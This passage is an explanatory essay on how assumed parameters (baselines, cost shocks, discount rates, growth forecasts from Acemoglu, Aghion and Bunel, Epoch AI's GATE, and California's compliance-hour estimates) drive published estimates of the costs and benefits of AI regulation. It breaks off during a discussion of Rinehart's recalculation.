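# How assumed parameters drive macroeconomic estimates of the costs and benefits of AI regulation

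## What a macroeconomic estimate of an AI rule consists of

Governments, think tanks, trade bodies and academic economists publish estimates of how rules on artificial intelligence (AI) would affect a whole economy, measured in jobs, lives or gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Each estimate compares two futures, one with the rule and one without it, and reports the difference. Nobody can observe either future in advance, so economists construct both from a handful of inputs, usually with a computer model that calculates the results.

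A macroeconomic estimate can depend heavily on one assumed input. The think tank Common Sense Institute (2025) estimated that Colorado's 2024 AI law would reduce employment by roughly 40,000 jobs in 2030. The law covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment, and it would have required companies to assess such systems for discrimination and notify consumers. The estimate follows from an assumption that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six sectors, including healthcare, finance and housing. The institute chose 1% partly because it had little data, and called the choice conservative. The assumption can't be checked against the law's actual effects, because Colorado repealed the law weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The duties in the replacement law begin on January 1, 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated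 Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

### The five inputs

The Colorado figure counts only costs. Estimating whether a rule does more good than harm requires five inputs: a baseline, a direct cost, a shock to the wider economy, the harm the rule prevents, and a discount rate.

The baseline is the path that the modeller expects the economy and the risks to follow without the rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency, in *Setting the Foundation* (2024), a chapter of its guidelines for economic analysis, asks for the likely course of events, business as usual, and warns against picking an outlier. The likely course is hard to identify for AI. Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, found forecasts ranging from growth close to its historical trend to explosive growth. They attribute most of the spread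 to contrasting assumptions, above all about whether AI only automates existing tasks or also speeds up research. The baseline also has to include the rules already in force and whatever firms would have done anyway. If a bank already tests its lending software for bias, a new law that requires the test adds little cost there and prevents little harm.

Direct cost is what firms and regulators spend on the rule itself, including staff hours, audits, legal advice and record-keeping. It is the easiest of the five inputs to base on evidence, because an analyst can ask firms what they spend.

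The shock is the change a modeller makes in a model of the whole economy to represent the rule. It may be a rise in production costs, as in the Colorado estimate, a fall in investment, or a fall in total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital used. Ideally the shock follows from the direct cost, but modellers often choose it separately. The Common Sense Institute, for example, did not derive its 1% from hours and wages. When the shock is a rise in production costs, the loss the model computes already includes the compliance cost, so adding that cost to the loss counts it twice.

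The harm prevented is estimated by multiplying several guesses: how much harm AI would do without the rule, what share of it the rule would remove, and what each unit of harm is worth in money. EPA tells analysts to put equal effort into costs and benefits, and to describe the likely size of any effect they cannot quantify. The Colorado study mostly leaves out effects on consumers, as it acknowledges. Leaving out the harm gives the same total as assuming that the rule prevents none.

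The last component is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits are marked down to their value today. Economists discount because people prefer to consume sooner and because capital invested now produces more later.

### The present-value formula

EPA's *Discounting Future Benefits and Costs* (2024) gives the standard formula that joins these inputs, the net present value (NPV):

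NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over t = 0, 1, 2, … n

Here t is the year, counting from the present (t = 0), and n is the last year in the analysis. Bₜ is the benefits in year t, mainly the harm prevented. Cₜ is the costs in year t, meaning the direct cost plus any wider loss from the shock that does not overlap with it. The discount rate r is written as a decimal, so 3% is 0.03. Σ means adding up the results for all the years. Each Bₜ and Cₜ is a difference from the baseline, so the baseline affects every term even though it has no symbol of its own.

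Suppose a rule costs $1 billion today and lowers the chance of a $50 billion loss thirty years from now by ten percentage points. The expected benefit is 10% of $50 billion, or $5 billion in year 30. EPA calculates that $5 billion in thirty years is worth $2.06 billion today at a discount rate of 3% and $657 million at 7%. The rule's net present value is therefore $1.06 billion at 3% and −$343 million at 7%. It changes sign at about 5.5%, the rule's break-even discount rate. The result also depends heavily on the assumed cut in risk. If the rule lowers the chance of the loss by five points instead of ten, the net present value at 3% falls to about $30 million.

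The discount rate can change the sign of a rule's net benefit only when costs and benefits fall at different times. If a rule against discrimination costs firms a steady sum each year and spares applicants a steady amount of harm each year, the discount rate changes the size of the net benefit but not its sign. It can change the sign for a rule against a distant catastrophe, because the costs come long before the benefits. In both cases the analyst must apply the same rate to costs and benefits because, as EPA points out, using two rates can make almost any policy look worthwhile.

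Published figures often depart from the formula. The formula adds up consumption in money, so it cannot include a count of jobs. The Common Sense Institute's cumulative losses for 2026 to 2036 are plain sums of the yearly figures, which is equivalent to setting r at zero. A job that stays lost for all eleven years is therefore counted eleven times. Other analysts report an annualised value, the constant yearly amount that has the same present value as the actual, uneven stream. At a 2% discount rate, a loss of $20,000 a year for ever has a present value of $1 million. A given cost has a smaller annualised value over a longer period, so annualised costs are comparable only over the same period.

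EPA published both chapters while the 2023 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, was in force. The office withdrew that version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The formula and the idea of a baseline are the same in both versions.

### Three families of model

Regional models cover a state, a county or a group of them. The Colorado figure comes from a model made by Regional Economic Models, Inc. (REMI). REMI's *Model Equations* (2021) describes thousands of simultaneous equations that combine four methods: input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others; general-equilibrium modelling, in which prices, wages, investment and output adjust together; econometrics, which estimates relationships statistically from past data; and economic geography, which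 deals with the advantages of being close to suppliers and workers. The user supplies the shock, and the model computes output, jobs, pay, prices, migration and trade for each year.

REMI's market-share equations matter especially for AI rules because a region's share of each market depends on its production costs relative to those of other regions. A cost that falls on Colorado alone therefore sends business elsewhere. In the single-region version of the model, the rest of the nation does not respond to what happens in the region, so a job that moves from Colorado to Texas counts as a loss with no matching gain. Such results are suitable for state budgeting, but adding them up would give a misleading national total.

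Overlapping-generations models are general-equilibrium models that follow households of every age, each deciding over a lifetime how much to work, spend and save. OG-USA is an open-source model of this type for the United States. Its engine, OG-Core, computes GDP, investment, consumption, wages, interest rates and tax revenue over time. It takes as given people's preferences, the pace of technical change, the government's fiscal rules and the shock being studied. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, used OG-USA to estimate that strict AI rules would cost Florida $38 billion a year. It assumed that the rules would make firms 1% less efficient and workers less productive. OG-USA represents production as a single representative firm that combines labour and capital. Because the model doesn't include AI, the institute had to express the rules as a general loss of efficiency.

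Integrated assessment models combine a model of the economy with a model of another system and put a value on the outcome. The best known is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus built for climate change. In DICE, production emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and a formula called the damage function calculates how much that warming reduces the economy's output. The user supplies the damage function, the discount rate and the paths of population and productivity, and the model computes emissions, warming and the carbon tax that would maximise welfare.

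*GATE* (2025), from the AI research group Epoch AI, applies the approach to AI. Investment pays for chips and research, which let AI take over more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Users set parameters such as the computing power needed for full automation and how strongly AI and human work depend on each other, and the model computes growth, investment and the pace of automation. It leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI. It also has no counterpart to DICE's damage function. A planner chooses the investment path that maximises the present value of household consumption, and none of the three modules subtracts losses from accidents or misuse. A modeller could use *GATE* to estimate how much growth a rule would forgo, but would need another source for the harm it would prevent.

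### Measured, borrowed, elicited and assumed inputs

Some inputs to these models are known much better than others. Measured inputs are observed directly. REMI (2024) lists official US employment and wage figures by industry, some of them by county. In OG-USA, the starting ratio of government debt to GDP, 0.78, comes from 2019 data.

Borrowed inputs come from a measurement of something similar in another place, period or population. *Computable General Equilibrium Modeling for Regional Analysis* explains that general-equilibrium modellers routinely borrow inputs because a model with many sectors has too many equations to estimate together. For example, OG-USA's *Calibration of Macroeconomic Parameters* takes its default elasticity of labour supply, which measures how strongly working hours respond to pay, from a 1986 study that put it at 0.4. It also cites a later paper that found estimates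 from 0 to 4 and argued for a higher value in models like OG-USA. The Common Sense Institute borrowed from a less similar setting for one part of its study. It took a 17% fall in venture-capital deals, which economists had estimated for Europe after the EU's data-protection regulation, and applied it to an AI law in Colorado.

Elicited inputs are expert judgements, preferably given as a range with probabilities attached. Informed opinion may be the best available basis for estimating the chance of an AI disaster larger than any that has happened, because there are no past events to count and no similar case to take an estimate from.

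An assumed parameter is a number that the modeller chooses without measuring the thing it stands for. For example, OG-USA sets foreign holdings of excess capital at 0.1 and gives no source. The 1% figures in the Colorado and Florida studies are also assumed. Such numbers tend to gain authority as other people repeat them. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) reported that the Common Sense Institute "projects" a 1% decline in Colorado's productivity because of the law, and they derived from it a national loss of up to 713,000 jobs. But the institute had taken the 1% from the Florida study, noted that it was solely an assumption, and computed what would follow if the same thing happened in Colorado.

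An assumed number is still an assumption after it has been run through a model, though output that breaks losses down by industry, year and type of income can make it look like a measurement. When the institute assumed that growth in venture investment would be 17% lower, it got 328 fewer jobs in 2030, and when it assumed 39.6%, it got 764. The input and the job loss both rose by a factor of 2.33, so for shocks of this size the model works as a multiplier. If the 1% run behaves in the same way, a cost rise of 0.5% would mean about 20,000 lost jobs and a rise of 2% about 80,000. REMI's thousands of equations don't help in choosing among these three cost assumptions.

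Those equations do contain evidence about, for example, how customers react to prices and how readily people move for better pay. That evidence supports the estimate of how a 1% rise in costs would change the number of jobs. It has no bearing on whether the law would raise costs by 1%, which is the part in doubt for a reader who wants to know what the law would do.

### Why climate economics is the precedent

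Economists have publicly disputed inputs of this kind for more than thirty years in estimating the social cost of carbon. US agencies have used this figure for the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide to judge rules on cars, power plants and appliances. It came from DICE and similar models, and estimating it takes a baseline for growth and emissions, a value for the harm from warming, and a discount rate for damage that will fall largely on people not yet born. The Stern Review, which the British government published in 2006, called for much faster action than Nordhaus did, mainly because it used a much lower discount rate. Critics objected that damage functions had hardly any evidence behind them at high temperatures. Successive US administrations raised and cut the official figure by changing the discount rate and by counting or ignoring harm outside the country. These disputes also led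 to open code, routine sensitivity tests and formal outside reviews, which estimates of AI rules mostly lack. AI modellers have a harder job in one respect. Climate economists disagree about what three degrees of warming would cost, but they can measure the warming, whereas AI has no agreed unit of hazard. The nearest thing in *GATE* is effective compute, the computing power available to AI after allowing for better algorithms. It is an index of how much work AI can do, and how danger rises with it is an open question.

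## Choosing how much growth AI is assumed to bring

A rule that slows AI can cost the economy at most the growth that AI would otherwise have added. The AI growth assumed in the baseline therefore sets the scale of the estimated cost before the analyst assumes anything about the rule.

Suppose AI's gain to GDP builds up evenly over ten years and then stays constant, and a rule delays the whole path by one year. In each of the ten years, GDP is lower than it would have been by a tenth of the final gain. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, the yearly loss is $45 billion if the final gain is 1.5% of GDP, $210 billion if it is 7% and $600 billion if it is 20%. The delayed path catches up in the eleventh year and the loss stops. The undiscounted total equals one year of the final gain, so the same rule leads to a loss of $450 billion, $2.1 trillion or $6 trillion,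 depending on the gain assumed.

The same calculation works when AI's contribution to growth varies from year to year. In any given year, a one-year delay costs the growth AI would have added that year, so an analyst can multiply the forecast contribution for that year by GDP.

The cost also scales with the assumed gain when a rule permanently removes a share of that gain. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) describes an International Monetary Fund study of Europe that assumed regulation would halve AI's reach in the regulated tasks, occupations and sectors. That assumption cut the estimated productivity gain by more than 30%. Because the study expected a gain of about 1% over five years, the loss is roughly 0.3% of output. A 30% cut to a forecast gain of 20% would be 6% of output.

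### Acemoglu's formula and its re-runs

The most widely reused growth estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applies Hulten's theorem, which implies that making part of the economy more productive raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of GDP. If tasks worth 5% of GDP become 10% cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.5% more productive. The theorem is an approximation for small changes. The formula is:

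TFP gain = share of GDP in the tasks AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

For the first term, Acemoglu estimates that about 20% of American tasks, weighted by pay, are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do most of the work in them, and that firms will find it profitable to use AI in 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying the two shares gives 4.6%. For the second term, he averages the results of two experiments, one with customer-service staff (a 14% gain) and one with professional writers (40%), to get a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour accounts for only a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. A 2024 version used a labour share of 0.57 and arrived at 0.71%. Acemoglu thinks these estimates may be too high, because the early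 experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check. Allowing for harder tasks brought the 2024 figure below 0.53%.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep Acemoglu's formula and the labour share of 0.57 but change the other three inputs. They raise the exposed share to 60%, using a study of the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks they contain. They raise the profitable share to 50%, because the 23% leaves out any fall in the cost of AI, and computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year. They raise the saving to 40% by including a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56% faster, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was narrowly defined. These inputs give 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8% over ten years, nearly ten times Acemoglu's 0.71%. The change in the exposed share multiplies the estimate by 3.0, the profitable share by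 2.2 and the saving by 1.5.

The largest of the three changes is also the least well supported. The 60% is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel simply assume that the share of GDP is similar. They acknowledge the uncertainty, reporting that the lowest and highest inputs they find in the literature give 0.07 and 1.24 points a year, an 18-fold range.

Different interpretations of the same task data can double the share of GDP assumed to be exposed to AI. The 20% estimate and that of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, both come from a 2023 classification by Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each an AI system could complete. The middle category, where AI could do 50% to 90% of the task, has a score of 0.5. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025) explains that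 Acemoglu read that score as "AI can do 50% of the work" and dropped the whole category because he counted only tasks above 50%. Arnon counts it with a weight of 70% and gives more weight to the category above it, which raises the exposed share of GDP from 20% to 40%.

Arnon keeps the 23%, adds an adoption curve based on earlier technologies such as cloud computing, and estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. On this path, a one-year delay would cost a $30 trillion economy about $27 billion in 2027 and about $60 billion in 2032, when AI's contribution to growth peaks. The trade association CCIA uses the Penn Wharton figure in its own estimate of the cost of AI rules.

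| Input | Acemoglu | Arnon | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% | 40% |
| TFP gain over about ten years | 0.66% | 1.5% | 6.8% |

The 23% figure deserves more scrutiny than it gets. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, the analysis of images, at 2024 costs, but two of the three estimates apply it to language models for the whole decade.

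### Units, borrowed forecasts and the White House table

Published forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. Labour productivity and GDP include the extra equipment that firms install once AI makes investment more worthwhile, whereas TFP leaves it out. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, OECD, 2024) estimates that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity. Its model has several sectors and accounts for an effect that the simple formula ignores, which is that if AI makes some sectors much more productive, the slower sectors take up a growing share of the economy and hold back overall growth. A later version, whose abstract is quoted in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), raises the TFP range to 0.3 to 0.9 points. In a follow-up on the G7 countries, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI adds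 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity in countries such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in countries such as Italy and Japan. The range within each group depends on how quickly firms adopt AI.

Other forecasts are not independent, because they take their growth assumptions from earlier ones. In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add about 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade, and 7% to world GDP. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), also uses 1.5 points a year, an assumption that Cunningham records as taken from Goldman Sachs and one other forecast. Growth of 1.5 points a year compounds to about 16% over a decade, but the BIS model turns it into GDP almost 30% higher, because productivity gains in one industry raise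 demand and investment in others. The model's output gain is also twice as large if AI improves the production of consumer goods instead of investment goods. The paper is useful evidence about how gains spread between industries, but not about whether AI will raise productivity growth by 1.5 points a year.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published by the White House Council of Economic Advisers in January 2026, lists many of these estimates side by side, along with figures from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. The last column of the table below applies the one-year delay to each estimate, treating the world figures as if they held for a $30 trillion economy.

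| Estimate | Region | Gain in GDP after ten years | Yearly cost of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US | 0.9% to 1.6% | $27 billion to $48 billion |
| Arnon | US | 1.5% | $45 billion |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | World | 1% to 15% | $30 billion to $450 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | World | 7% | $210 billion |
| *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* | US | 20% to 45% | $600 billion to $1.35 trillion |

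The lowest estimates are mainly about AI's later effect on productivity, which AI investment doesn't measure. A data centre adds to GDP in the year a firm builds it, whether or not the AI inside later makes anybody more productive. So the 1.3% annualised rate at which AI investment raised GDP in the first half of 2025 doesn't rule out those estimates, though the council argues that it seems to.

The last figure in the council's list, 45% or more, comes from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson on machines that could do every human job. It is a yearly growth rate, while the others are one-off gains in the level of GDP. An economy that grows 45% a year for a decade ends up about 41 times its original size. The council says such AI would lead to "a very different world" and leaves it out of its analysis. The other estimates in its list all assume that AI can only partly replace human labour.

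### How *GATE* produces explosive growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* covers the case that the council leaves out. Each year its planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, research into better chips and research into better algorithms. The last three add to effective compute. The share of tasks that AI can do depends on how much effective compute has gone into the largest AI system. Below a starting threshold, more compute automates no additional tasks. Above it, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until a second threshold at which AI can do every task.

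The "FLOP gap" is the number of powers of ten between the two thresholds (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). A tenfold increase in compute automates a fifth of the remaining human tasks if the gap is five, and a tenth if it is ten. *GATE* identifies this gap and the total compute required for full automation as the main controls on the speed of automation.

In an ordinary economy, growth from reinvested output slows down because machines accumulate faster than workers and each new machine adds less. When AI can do every task, investment adds workers too, so this slowdown no longer occurs. According to Cunningham, the model's default settings produce growth of 30% a year by 2035. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said he does not expect growth like that within ten years. The model also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at about $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output,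 which is a good reason to treat its path as an upper benchmark rather than a forecast.

The other influential parameter measures how far plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. *GATE* calls it ρ (rho) and sets it to −0.65 by default, though users can choose any value from −5 to −0.2. The more negative the value, the more the remaining human tasks limit total output. If AI makes a third of all tasks effectively free, while the other workers stay in their current tasks and the stock of ordinary capital does not change, *GATE*'s production formula gives a 50% rise in output with ρ at −0.65 but only 9% with ρ at −3. Epoch AI based the default on economy-wide studies that found elasticities of substitution between 0.45 and 0.87 but predate the technology the model describes.

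Users can vary these numbers but not every assumption. *GATE* has a fixed list of tasks, so people never find new kinds of work, and by default workers whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks without friction. One option makes investors uncertain about how far automation will go, but the true path still always ends in full automation. The developers suggest that users could represent regulation as a cap on the size of training runs. The cost of such a cap would depend heavily on the FLOP gap, for which evidence is limited.

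### Tracing the disagreement to things that can be measured

Several writers in 2026 tried to trace the spread of forecasts to a few disputed assumptions. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) identifies three: whether AI will master tasks with no clear measure of success, whether regulation and institutional inertia will hold back its use, and whether it can automate research. The article gives indicators for each. If AI masters tasks without clear measures of success, wage gaps between occupations should narrow faster than retraining could explain. If regulation and inertia don't hold back its use, adoption should speed up in regulated sectors such as health care. If AI automates research, patents per dollar of research spending should rise. In May 2026 the article judged that the evidence so far favoured the low forecasts, but stressed that the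 high forecasts are about later years. A modeller could use the article's indicators with current data.

The article also compares figures in different units. It describes the gap between Acemoglu's 0.71% and an 18% scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh as 25-fold, but 0.71% is a ten-year total and 18% is a yearly rate. In yearly terms, the gap is about 250-fold.

Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, give a similar list: the share of tasks AI can do, the speed of adoption, and how much firms invest in training and reorganisation. They conclude that the forecasts differ more in their assumptions than in their data. Their list also includes regulation, which matters most when estimating the cost of a rule. Some forecasts are low partly because forecasters expect licensing, liability and AI laws to slow adoption. An analyst who uses such a forecast as the baseline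 and subtracts the cost of one of those laws counts the same slowdown twice.

Verschuere and Cameron, writing in the Stigler Center's ProMarket at the University of Chicago, attribute the disagreement to estimating growth, jobs and prices in separate models, and to focusing on what AI can do instead of how fast firms reorganise around it. They limit each industry's gains using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If a fifth of a job has to stay human, even an infinitely fast AI makes the job at most five times quicker. They cap AI's share of the work at about 12% in construction and 68% in information, technology and finance, and forecast a long-run gain of about $2 trillion a year in American output. The forecast depends heavily on these caps, which they say do not rise as AI improves because regulation, physical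 work and personal relationships set them. Someone who accepts *GATE* would reject that claim. Both disclose that they work for a trading firm that could profit if AI-related assets rise.

The best measurement of such a ceiling so far comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The full set of tools, up to agents that work unattended, raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of finished releases by 30%. The number of new apps generally rose in four large app marketplaces, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether customers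 have yet to find them.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, based on how the gains shrink at each stage. In *GATE*, this corresponds to a ρ of −3, the value that cut the output gain from 50% to 9% in the example above. The estimate covers only one industry over a few years, while *GATE*'s ρ is meant to describe the whole economy over decades, during which firms can redesign their work and AI can take over reviewing and releasing as well. Still, the estimate was measured on AI itself, so an analyst should have a reason for keeping −0.65.

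The same study shows how quickly older inputs become outdated. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next lines of code, raised saved changes by about 40% and releases by about 10%. The gain in releases from later tools was roughly three times as large. Most inputs to Acemoglu's formula date from the autocomplete era or earlier. Eloundou and colleagues classified tasks in 2023, the writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and the programming experiment used an early version of GitHub Copilot. Arnon's September 2025 estimate still uses the 2023 classification, and its average savings come mostly from the same generation of experiments.

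Newer data give higher estimates. A blog post, *AI Economics* (2026), compares Acemoglu's inputs with usage data released in January 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The early experiments found that people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. With the usage data, the same kind of calculation gives 1.8 percentage points of growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after corrections. These speed-ups probably overstate what AI would do for the average task, because people choose which tasks to give a chatbot and presumably choose those it does well. Even the corrected range is at least ten times Acemoglu's 0.07.

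### Matching the growth to the risk

The growth a modeller assumes from AI implies a level of AI capability, and the harm a rule might prevent depends on that same capability. AI that can do nearly every job can also do the work of a hacker, a weapons designer or a propagandist. A baseline should therefore include risks that match the AI capability behind its growth, whether that growth is modest or explosive.

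Taking the growth assumption from one scenario and the risk assumption from another can reverse the answer. The one-year delay costs $450 billion in total if AI's effect is limited and adds 1.5% to GDP, and $6 trillion if AI is very powerful and adds 20%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the delay also reduces the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point in the limited scenario, which is worth $100 billion, and by ten points in the powerful one, which is worth $10 trillion. Without discounting, the delay then has a net cost of $350 billion in the limited scenario and a net benefit of $4 trillion in the powerful one. An analyst who combines the growth of the powerful scenario with the risk of the limited one reports a net cost of $5.9 trillion, while the opposite combination gives a net benefit of $9.55 trillion. Different risk figures would change all four results,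 but the two mixed results describe worlds that nobody expects.

*GATE* has no damage function, so anyone who combines its growth estimates with estimates of harm has to take the harm from another source, which may assume a different level of AI capability. The economist Charles Jones has built models in which growth and danger come from the same AI. Modellers who use separate sources need, for consistency, at least to state the level of AI capability behind each input and check that the levels match.

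The same rule applies to wages and jobs. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of 18% growth, wages fall by about 85%, and Verschuere and Cameron's $2 trillion figure comes with a loss of about 20 million American jobs. They criticise forecasts of large productivity gains that don't account for where the displaced wages go. An analyst who counts the output forgone in such a scenario as a cost of regulation should also count the job losses that the regulation would postpone. Faster growth also usually calls for a higher discount rate, because the people who receive the later benefits will be richer.

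## Costing compliance from hours, wages and the number of firms covered

Analysts usually build up the direct cost of a rule from three inputs:

Direct cost = firms covered × hours of work per firm × cost of an hour

The estimate is the product of hours per firm, hourly wages and the number of firms covered, so errors in these inputs compound. An analyst who sets each one 50% too high gets a total about 3.4 times the correct figure, even though each input may look reasonable on its own.

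The most detailed worked example for AI rules comes from California, where the privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, proposed rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act in 2024. Firms would have to audit their cybersecurity every year, write a risk assessment before using personal data in ways that threaten privacy, and tell people when software makes important decisions about them and let them opt out. State law requires an economic assessment of any regulation with an impact above $50 million. Economists from the consultancy Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and from California State University, Sacramento, wrote the assessment of these rules, and the agency submitted it to the California Department of Finance (2024) for comment.

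### The California assessment, input by input

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, found no database of the firms that the privacy law covers, so they estimated the number. From payroll data, they estimated that 24,667 firms in California have revenue above $28 million, which is enough to bring a firm under the law. They added 27,159 smaller firms in industries where a firm could plausibly handle the personal data of 100,000 people, and assumed that every one of them does. Adding 500 registered data brokers brings the total to 52,326, which they acknowledge is probably too high. If firms with fewer than five employees never handle that much data, the number of smaller firms covered falls to 5,541 and the total to about 31,000.

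Behnke and colleagues allow 120 hours per firm for risk assessments, a figure that came from talking to people in the industry. A full risk assessment takes several employees months, but they count only the organising and record-keeping because they think other laws already oblige firms to weigh the harm from using personal data against the benefit. The figure therefore depends partly on what firms are assumed to do already, and an analyst who thought few firms do this weighing today would use a much larger number.

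The hourly rate is $56.40, the unweighted average of the state's wage figures for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). Nobody measured how the work divides among them. If lawyers did half of it and the other two groups a quarter each, the rate would be $67.45, about 20% higher. At $56.40, a risk assessment costs a firm $6,768.

The hours estimated for the automated-decision rules are less well supported. Behnke and colleagues assume that a firm needs 240 to 360 hours, working four to six hours a day for 60 working days, or about a quarter of a year. They describe this as their own understanding of the new duties, informed by what experts had told them about the other rules. At a software developer's wage of $91.14 an hour, compliance would cost each firm $21,874 to $32,810.

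They also had no data on how many of the 52,326 firms make automated decisions of the kind the rules cover. They averaged the costs for 25%, 50% and 100% of firms, which gives $207 million in the first year for risk assessments and $835 million for automated decisions. This is the same as assuming that 58% of firms are covered, a share that nobody argued for. The automated-decision estimate could equally be $286 million (a quarter of firms at 240 hours) or $1.72 billion (every firm at 360 hours).

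For each later year, the assessment uses 15% to 30% of the first-year cost. Behnke and colleagues based this range, in the cybersecurity part of the assessment, on what firms pay to renew certification under existing security standards. They then applied it to automated decisions, while acknowledging that they could not tell how fast the use of such software would grow. At a 2% discount rate, later years make up 55% to 71% of the ten-year cost of the automated-decision rules, so most of that estimate depends on percentages based on cybersecurity certification.

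The whole package costs $3.5 billion in the first year. Cybersecurity audits account for $2.0 billion of that, and the two AI-related parts account for about 30%.

Consultants for the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), objected to the estimate's wages and scope. They calculated that 30% higher pay rates would add more than $1 billion to the cost. Their larger objection was that the formula leaves out lasting effects on firms' operations and productivity, though they conceded that these are harder to quantify. Behnke and colleagues had considered one such effect. The draft would have stopped firms from using personal data when the risk to privacy outweighed the benefit, which could reduce their revenue. They set that loss at zero on the ground that laws against unfair business practices already forbid such uses. Changing the hours or wages cannot account for lost business, so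 an analyst who rejects the zero has to estimate it separately, usually as a shock in a model of the whole economy.

### What the narrower final rules did to the estimate

The California Privacy Protection Agency cut the rules back in 2025 before adopting them. The automated-decision rules now apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision, such as one about a job or a loan. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* lowers the estimated ten-year cost of the whole package from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Risk assessments account for $621 million of the new total and automated decisions for $448 million.

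The Privacy World law blog post *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reported an 83% saving on the automated-decision rules. Nearly all of that saving, and perhaps all of it, comes from a lower estimate of how many firms are covered. The agency now expects the rules to cover 10% of firms, or 5,233, down from 58%, which is itself an 83% fall. It attributes the 10% to its "knowledge and expertise". The rules are narrower, but the size of the saving depends on which of the three earlier scenarios was closest to the truth. The saving is 60% compared with the 25% scenario and 90% compared with the 100% scenario.

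Another part of the fall comes from a changed baseline. The agency decided that every firm should already be using a cybersecurity framework to comply with existing law, so it cut audit hours by 30% for all firms. Behnke and colleagues had applied that cut only to the firms that experts believed were using one, which was 10% to 50% of firms depending on size. The new figure is right for isolating what the rule adds to existing law, but it will underestimate what firms spend if many of them have been ignoring that law.

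Elsewhere the method is easy to follow. The draft required firms to attach a note to any personal information whose accuracy a consumer disputed. Behnke and colleagues priced this at ten and a half hours of a developer's time for each of the 52,326 firms, or $50.1 million. They allowed half an hour for adding a few sentences to letters refusing consumers' requests, which came to $1.5 million. The agency dropped both duties, and the estimate fell by $51.6 million. A critic who thinks half an hour is too little for the letters can substitute another number and see the effect at once.

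The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the initial cost at between $6,058 and $38,225 for a small business and up to $65,312 for a typical business. The $6,058 figure is close to the cost of a risk assessment alone.

### Rinehart's recalculation

Other analysts have reused the California numbers to estimate what AI laws would cost more generally. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, changes each of the three inputs in turn.

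Rinehart first objects to averaging the scenarios for firm coverage. He prefers to assume that all 52,326 firms are covered, which multiplies the cost by 1.7. He is right that the average has no clear meaning, but the automated-decision rules apply only to firms that use the technology in certain ways. Full coverage is therefore an upper bound, and the agency has since lowered its assumption to a tenth of the firms.

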